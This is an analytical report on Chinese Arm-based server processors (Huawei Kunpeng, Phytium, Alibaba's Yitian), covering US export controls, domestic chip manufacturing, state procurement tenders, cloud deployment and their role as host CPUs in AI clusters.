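Huawei lost access to its foundry, TSMC, soon after it regained Arm's support. In May 2020 the US extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed, and in August it widened the rule to cover almost any chip meant for the company. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in September.

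The loss was severe because Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest and most advanced customers. According to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first process with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine patterns on silicon, and Huawei and Apple were among the first customers for its 5 nm process.

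Export controls disrupted the next Kunpeng. In 2019 WikiChip Fuse expected a Kunpeng 930 in about 2021, with a faster core, two threads per core, Arm's first scalable vector instructions and DDR5 memory. No such chip reached the market on time. Two of the planned features, multithreading and DDR5, appeared in the Kunpeng 920B in 2024.

In August 2025, a user of the social network X took apart a processor named Kunpeng 930. It had four dies with the cores and a large fifth die for connections to memory and other devices. According to TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025), some reports attributed the core dies to TSMC's 5 nm process and the connecting die to SMIC, China's most advanced foundry. Others attributed the core dies to SMIC as well, on its newest process, N+3.

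TSMC is somewhat more likely. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the N+3 process in a Huawei phone only in December, more than three months after the teardown. Huawei had also stockpiled TSMC's chips before the cut-off. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* traced the 5 nm processor in a laptop that Huawei released in late 2023 to TSMC, although many people had assumed that SMIC made it. It found that the chip was packaged in the 35th week of 2020, shortly before deliveries ended.

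If TSMC did make the Kunpeng 930's cores, the chip shows how well Huawei prepared for the cut-off but reveals little about Chinese manufacturing. A stockpile can support a few products for a few years before it runs out.

### Domestic manufacture of Kunpeng chips

SMIC probably makes the newest Kunpeng processors, since Huawei has no legal route to TSMC. The best public evidence of what SMIC can make for Huawei comes from Huawei's phone chips. In 2023 Huawei returned to designing its own flagship phone chips with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC made on its N+2 process. The later Kirin 9030 uses N+3.

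STEEL Team and colleagues cut open the Kirin 9030 and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. SMIC packed in transistors about as densely as TSMC, even though SMIC has no EUV machines. It uses older lithography and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass costs money, and a slight misalignment can spoil the chip.

A denser chip is not necessarily more efficient. The Kirin's fastest core drew 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core drew 1 watt and did 20% more integer work, which is more than five times as much work per watt. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's core design and part from the manufacturing process, since Apple uses newer TSMC technology. A server CPU is a different product, but it would have the same weakness, which would raise a data centre's electricity and cooling costs.

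Server processors also need more silicon than phone chips, and large dies are harder to make. In a simple model with defects scattered at random, the share of working dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. If D were 0.5, about half of dies the size of the Kirin 9030 (roughly 1.4 square centimetres) would work, but only 6% of dies four times as large would. SMIC's defect rate is not public, so these figures are illustrative, but the effect of die size gives Huawei good reason to build a server processor from several smaller dies, since it can discard the defective ones before joining the rest.

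Huawei can have processors made in China, but there is little evidence on volume, and it has not shown that it can get as many as a national cloud market would need. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The admission came with an announcement mainly about Ascend accelerators and gave no figure for Kunpeng. Ascend and Kunpeng presumably compete with each other and with phone chips for SMIC's advanced capacity, so making more Ascends may leave less for server CPUs.

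### Phytium on the Entity List

The US added Phytium to the Entity List on 8 April 2021 with six other Chinese organisations. Four were the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other two were Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, which both work on processors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the seven had obtained American items for activities that supported China's military, its "destabilizing military modernization efforts" or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department said they were involved in building supercomputers for military users. Janes' *US adds Chinese supercomputing groups to its Entity List* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as calling supercomputing vital to developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. China's foreign ministry rejected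 the listing as an attempt to suppress Chinese technology companies.

The official notice gives the same reasons for all seven organisations and does not describe what Phytium itself did. A Washington Post report from the day before, citing former US officials and Western analysts, described a military research centre that used a supercomputer to simulate the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. The supercomputer used Phytium processors made by TSMC.

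Phytium's suppliers now needed a licence for every item subject to US export rules, including American chip-design software, and officials would review applications with a presumption of denial. The listing did not by itself put Phytium under the foreign direct product rule, but TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from the company. In October 2022 the US applied a version of the rule to 28 organisations already on the list, including Phytium.

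Phytium has nevertheless released new server processors, including the 80-core S5000C-E. It is unclear which foundry makes them or what process it uses. The foundry is most likely Chinese, in which case Phytium has to compete with Huawei for capacity if it wants an advanced process.

### Yitian's uncertain supply

Alibaba was under no such restrictions when it introduced the Yitian 710 in 2021, and could have the chip made on a 5 nm process that no Chinese foundry offered. A repeat order would be harder because in January 2025 the US told foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI processor unless they could show otherwise. For a Chinese design, the main way to do so was to establish that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Yitian 710 has 60 billion, so TSMC could need a US licence to make it, even though it is an ordinary server CPU.

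To have SMIC make Yitian, T-Head would have to redo much of the chip's physical layout, because engineers fit a layout to one foundry's process. The resulting chip would probably be slower or use more power. It is also unclear whether T-Head is developing a successor. Although Yitian started with the best manufacturing of the three lines, its future may now be the least certain.

### Alternatives to Arm

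Loongson, a Beijing processor company, rejects licensing foreign instruction sets. Its chairman, Hu Weiwu, has long argued that China cannot build an independent computer industry on Arm or x86, because their foreign owners control how the technology develops and who may use it. In 2021 Loongson introduced its own instruction set, LoongArch.

Arm's suspension of Huawei is a good argument for Hu's position, because nobody could have suspended Huawei's rights to an instruction set it owned. The loss of TSMC doesn't support his position, because the foreign direct product rule depends on how a foundry makes a chip and for whom, and applies equally to Arm, LoongArch and any other instruction set. The United States added Loongson to the Entity List in 2023 despite the company's independence from Arm.

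RISC-V is an open alternative to Arm's instruction set. Anyone may use it without a licence fee, no company can terminate that right, and engineers in many countries write software for it. The organisation that maintains it moved from the US to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about trade restrictions. T-Head designs RISC-V cores under the name XuanTie, and in 2025 Alibaba introduced one for servers, the C930. However, the standard does not include a fast core, so a firm that leaves Arm has to design one or license it from another company. It also has to wait for business software that already runs on Arm to be ported to RISC-V.

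Arm argues for staying with its architecture. It counts more than 22 million developers who work with its technology, far more than a new instruction set could attract quickly. In an interview quoted in SupplyChainBrain's *Arm CEO Sides With Nvidia Against U.S. Export Limits on China*, Haas also warned that limits on access would "force other ecosystems to grow up". He was arguing against export controls, but he also conceded that Chinese firms would have alternatives to Arm.

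Huawei and Phytium both kept designing Arm processors after the US put them on the Entity List. This is reasonable as long as manufacturing limits them more than access to chip designs does. If they moved to a new instruction set, they would lose much of their software and still not regain access to TSMC. That could change if Arm or a government withdrew the rights to future versions of the architecture, and T-Head's work on RISC-V gives Alibaba some protection against this.

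## Use in Chinese clouds, state procurement and AI systems

State-owned companies now order Chinese Arm servers by the tens of thousands, and Huawei has put millions of Kunpeng cores into its own cloud. There is much less evidence that private companies buy these servers when they are free to choose others. In AI systems, Kunpeng processors are mainly used alongside Huawei's own accelerators.

### Xinchuang and the security evaluation

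Xinchuang, an abbreviation of the Chinese for "IT application innovation", is the government's programme to replace foreign hardware and software in its own offices and in state-linked organisations. Demand comes from government, finance, energy and the defence industry. An industry report described in Yicai's *报告：中国算力总规模世界第二，五大细分赛道增势明确* (2026) forecasts that policy will keep demand growing steadily.

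Policy strongly influences what these buyers choose. According to Sinolytics, a China-focused consultancy, domestic CPUs accounted for 61% of public-sector desktop purchases in 2025 but only about 20% of the overall market. The main winners in the public sector were Kunpeng and Hygon, a Beijing company whose processors are compatible with x86.

In December 2023 China's finance ministry told government bodies to require that the processors in computers they buy pass a "security and reliability" evaluation by the China Information Security Evaluation Center. Phytium's S5000C-E passed in March 2025 with a level II rating, the same as Hygon's C86-4G. BestHub's *What’s Driving China’s Server Market Surge in 2024?* describes level II as the highest rating, but Architects' Tech Alliance's *Nine Domestic AI Chips Earn Top‑Tier Security Certification* lists level I as the highest. The latter also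 reports that nine Chinese AI chips passed in May 2026, including two from Huawei and two from Alibaba.

The evaluators evidently accept processors that use a British or American company's instruction set, so a Phytium chip counts as domestic for state buyers. Loongson's chairman would define "domestic" differently.

### The carriers' orders

China's state-owned telecom carriers are the easiest buyers to follow because they publish their tenders. In June 2026, China Telecom named the winners of an order for 40,000 servers for 2026 and 2027, with a budget ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan ($1.7 billion). Liu (2026), in *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance*, reports that 28,000 of them are Arm servers. The other 12,000 are "C86" servers, which use Chinese x86-compatible processors, so the order apparently includes no Intel or AMD processors.

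China Mobile completed a larger purchase in July. Of the roughly 62,900 servers it bought, 40,896 use Arm processors, according to C114's *177亿元！中国移动2026-2027年PC服务器集采落地，谁是最大赢家？* (2026). That is 65%, slightly below the 70% in China Telecom's order. In 2025 China Unicom sought 87,000 servers, most built on Huawei's or Hygon's technology.

Huawei did not bid for the China Telecom order. It sells processors and other parts to the server makers that bid, so it can earn money whichever of them wins. One of them, Huakun Zhenyu, has assembled servers from Huawei's key components since its founding in 2020, according to DIGITIMES's *華鯤振宇伺服器與華為深度合作 2025年起向海外布局 東協、中亞、南亞已有客戶 結合地端AI應用擴海外市場* (2026). Huakun Zhenyu won about 2.28 billion yuan of China Mobile's 17.7 billion, more than any other bidder.

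China Telecom did not name the winning servers' processors in its notices. All six winners of the Arm package have public links to Kunpeng, so Kunpeng probably accounts for most of the 28,000 machines.

The two carriers' Arm orders come to about 69,000 servers. Chinese customers bought 4.727 million servers in 2025 (Deng and Huang, 2026, *年销超4600亿元 中国服务器产业强劲增长*), so the orders equal about 1.5% of one year's sales. Since they cover two years, the annual share is nearer 0.7%. The orders account for a larger share by value, since China Mobile's servers cost about 280,000 yuan each on average, almost three times the average for all servers sold in 2025.

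### Phytium's customers

In August 2026 Phytium announced an order for nearly 3,000 two-processor servers using its S5000C-E chip, from a buyer that runs government security and public-safety systems. According to 快科技, the servers will handle core applications, cloud computing and large data sets, and Phytium had already placed more than 10,000 S5000C-series servers with banks, central state-owned companies and similar customers. The figures come from Phytium, but if they are right, its chips are now used well beyond office desktops.

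Phytium's processors are also used outside the data centre. All five suppliers in China Mobile's 2025–2026 order for small indoor 5G base stations used the S5000C-M, a chip that Phytium and China Mobile developed together. According to Chen's *国产CPU首次在5G扩皮基站实现规模化应用*, such equipment had long depended on foreign processors. Changing the processor in a base station is easier than changing those in a bank's systems because a base station runs a narrow, fixed set of programs.

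The state also supports Phytium less directly. Phytium (2026) announced that the regulator of China's central state-owned companies had included the S5000C in a catalogue of 263 recommended technologies. Phytium's presence at the carriers still looks small next to Huawei's. China Great Wall, a Phytium shareholder that builds servers around its chips, won only about 69 million yuan of China Mobile's server order.

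### Market shares

Good public figures for each CPU maker's share of Chinese servers are lacking. The closest substitute is the research firm IDC's count of 1.423 million servers with "non-IA" chips in China in 2025. "Non-IA" probably means not based on Intel architecture, or x86. Securities Times' *华鲲振宇：2025年中国非IA芯片服务器出货量份额第一* relays these figures from Huakun Zhenyu, which had the largest share at 13.7%. Non-IA shipments grew by 24.3%, compared with 4.4% for the whole market.

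Huakun Zhenyu's share comes to about 195,000 servers in one year, nearly three times the two carriers' combined Arm orders. The tenders therefore account for only a small part of the demand for Huawei's technology.

If "non-IA" means non-x86, roughly 30% of the 4.727 million servers sold used non-x86 chips. That share is better read as an upper limit for Chinese Arm CPUs than as an estimate, because the category could include foreign Arm chips and Chinese chips with other instruction sets. The server total also comes from a different survey, which put the market's growth at 14.7% rather than 4.4%.

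Revenue shares can mislead even more. Arm machines accounted for more than 45% of the world's server revenue in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, but that revenue includes the expensive accelerators in the same machines. UBS put Arm's share of the server CPU market at only 17.7% in the same quarter.

### Alibaba's and Huawei's clouds

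Alibaba runs China's largest cloud and Huawei the second largest, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei Cloud Review and Global Sales Partner Policies for 2026*. Each can therefore create demand for its own CPUs by running its services on them.

Alibaba began renting out Yitian machines by invitation in 2022. Tom's Hardware reported that it offered 100 four-core virtual machines, which would need just over three Yitian chips in total. Later that year Alibaba said its own CPUs would supply a fifth of its cloud's new computing capacity within two years. It is unclear whether it met that goal, or what share of its servers use Yitian today. Yang and Li found Yitian machines cheaper by the hour than comparable Intel ones, which gives customers whose software runs on Arm a financial reason to choose them.

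The number of Kunpeng cores in Huawei's cloud rose from 9 million to 15 million in the year to September 2025, according to Huawei Cloud (2025). The extra 6 million cores would fill about 47,000 servers if each server had two 64-core chips, which is more than the two carriers' Arm orders for an average year. Huawei Cloud lists video conversion, databases, web applications and "cloud phones" among the cores' uses.

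Companies use cloud phones, which are Android phones simulated on a server, to test apps or run mobile games. Phone apps are usually compiled for Arm, so an Arm server can run them without translation. This gives Kunpeng an advantage over x86 that doesn't depend on state policy.

Huawei's figures are nevertheless weak evidence that Kunpeng was a free commercial choice. The Entity List limits what Huawei can buy from Intel and AMD, so it would have strong reasons to fill its cloud with Kunpeng even if the chip were inferior. Also, some of the cloud's customers are state bodies.

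### Moving software from x86

Besides recompiling its software, a customer who moves from x86 to Arm usually has to list every program and library in use, find Arm versions or replacements, and rewrite any code that uses x86 vector instructions. An x86 processor largely preserves the order in which other cores see a core's writes to memory, but an Arm processor may change it. A program with a hidden timing error can therefore work for years on x86 and fail after the move to Arm.

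The cost of rebuilding x86 software for Arm favours Hygon. Chai Daixuan of the consultancy CIC, quoted in Securities Times' *CPU重回AI算力聚光灯下 本土厂商获“替代窗口”*, called this cost extremely high for companies when describing a weakness of Nvidia's Arm CPU, and Kunpeng and Phytium face the same problem. A state buyer who chooses Hygon can satisfy the xinchuang rules and keep most of its software, which helps explain why China Telecom reserved 30% of its order for C86 machines.

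A recent shortage of foreign chips has given all Chinese CPU makers a chance to win customers. Intel and AMD have raised server CPU prices by about 10–15% since March 2026, and a supply-chain source told Securities Times that typical delivery times had grown to 8–12 weeks, from one or two. Some private buyers may turn to Kunpeng, but Hygon's chips are easier for them to adopt.

Huawei has tried to make the move to Arm cheaper with openEuler, a Linux-based operating system that it started and later gave to a Chinese open-source foundation. Several Chinese firms build their own commercial operating systems on openEuler, so a software company that tests a program on it has less work to do for each of those systems. openEuler also runs on x86, so a customer can change the operating system first and the processor later. Huawei Cloud says it has adapted Kunpeng to more than 25,000 applications.

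In September 2026 Huawei said that openEuler had passed 20 million installations and was China's leading server operating system, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). This number does not reliably indicate Kunpeng sales, because it can include x86 machines and one server can run many installations. openEuler also supports several instruction sets, so it could help customers move from Arm to RISC-V.

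### What a host CPU does

During training, the host CPU reads examples from storage, converts them into the form the model needs and sends them to the accelerators with instructions on what to calculate. It also saves copies of the partly trained model so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. When people use the finished model, the CPU receives their requests, splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), groups requests into batches and returns the answers.

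AI agents give CPUs more work. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, therefore expects data centres to go from one CPU for every four GPUs to equal numbers in 2026. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, described a shift from one CPU for every eight GPUs to equal numbers, or even four CPUs per GPU. The forecasts are rough, because both companies sell CPUs and the two executives disagree on the starting ratio, but the reason they give for the change is sound.

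More CPUs cannot make up for a lack of accelerators, partly because their memory is too slow. To generate a token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or 37 gigabytes at one byte each. The Yitian 710 can read at most 307 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 8 tokens a second for a single user (307 ÷ 37). According to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, Huawei's Ascend 950DT reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, which would allow about 108 tokens a second, although the whole model would have to be spread over several chips.

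A chip that serves many users at once can read each parameter once and use it several times. Arithmetic then becomes the main limit, and accelerators are also far faster at it. A server CPU can still run a small model acceptably, as Yitian did with Llama 3.

### Arm cores in Huawei's AI systems

Huawei uses Arm cores inside its AI accelerators as well as in the host processors that accompany them. The original Ascend 910 of 2019 contained 16 TaiShan cores from the Kunpeng 920, enough to run a full operating system without a separate host, according to TechInsights. Huawei still sold a server, the Atlas 800, that combined eight Ascend 910s with four Kunpeng 920s, presumably because 16 cores could not prepare data fast enough. The Ascend 950 has eight Armv8 cores, so Huawei's rights to Arm's instruction set matter for its AI chips too.

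CloudMatrix384, a large AI system in Huawei's cloud, joins 384 Ascend accelerators and 192 Kunpeng CPUs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 48 nodes, each with eight accelerators and four CPUs. Programs on the CPUs communicate with the rest of the data centre. The CPUs' memory forms a shared pool that stores the results of calculations on earlier text, so the accelerators need not repeat them when a conversation continues.

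The accelerators read this pool directly and exchange data with each other over UnifiedBus without going through a CPU. Kunpeng's core speed therefore matters less than it would in a database server. A slower host can suffice when the accelerators do most of the computation and do not have to wait for it.

Huawei Cloud uses CloudMatrix384 commercially to serve DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models to customers, with software described in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 systems with the Ascend 910C were in operation, up from about 300 a year earlier. If all were as large as CloudMatrix384, they would contain about 192,000 Kunpeng CPUs. The two carriers' Arm servers would need about 138,000, assuming two in each. AI may therefore already be a larger use of Kunpeng than the best-known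 state tenders.

Huawei is also preparing Kunpeng for AI agents. openEuler (2026) describes agent sandboxes on Kunpeng SuperPoDs, where servers share the files needed to start a sandbox instead of each downloading a copy. Huawei (2026) says a sandbox service in its cloud starts within 100 milliseconds. Neither announcement gives the number of customers.

### Host CPUs in other Chinese AI clusters

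Huawei supplies only a minority of China's AI accelerators, which limits Kunpeng's use as a host CPU. Of about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, Nvidia supplied roughly 2.2 million, Huawei 812,000 and T-Head 265,000, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. At CloudMatrix384's ratio of one CPU to two accelerators, Huawei's cards would need about 406,000 Kunpengs. The true number is probably lower, because Huawei also sells Ascend accelerators as plug-in cards that can go into servers with other CPUs.

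Nvidia's accelerators are usually paired with Intel or AMD processors, or with Nvidia's own Arm CPUs. It is unclear how many of T-Head's accelerators use a Yitian as their host CPU. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Lenovo sells a design that accepts several makes of CPU and accelerator, so that customers can swap parts. Such flexibility lets Chinese Arm CPUs compete for use in AI servers but does not guarantee that customers will choose them.

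Tenders are less useful for identifying the CPUs in AI servers than those in ordinary servers. In November 2026 China Telecom sought about 5,248 AI servers. Global Times' *Can China’s chips power its AI boom?* (2026) argues that such notices let outsiders see how China builds its AI systems, but its account of the tender does not identify the host CPUs.

Internet companies matter more than the carriers in this market, accounting for about two thirds of Chinese customers' spending on AI servers in 2025 (170 billion of 253 billion yuan). The Chinese government encourages them to buy Chinese chips, but they are freer than ministries to choose a processor for its speed and software. ByteDance, one of the largest, has chosen Arm's own finished CPU for some of its agent sandboxes.
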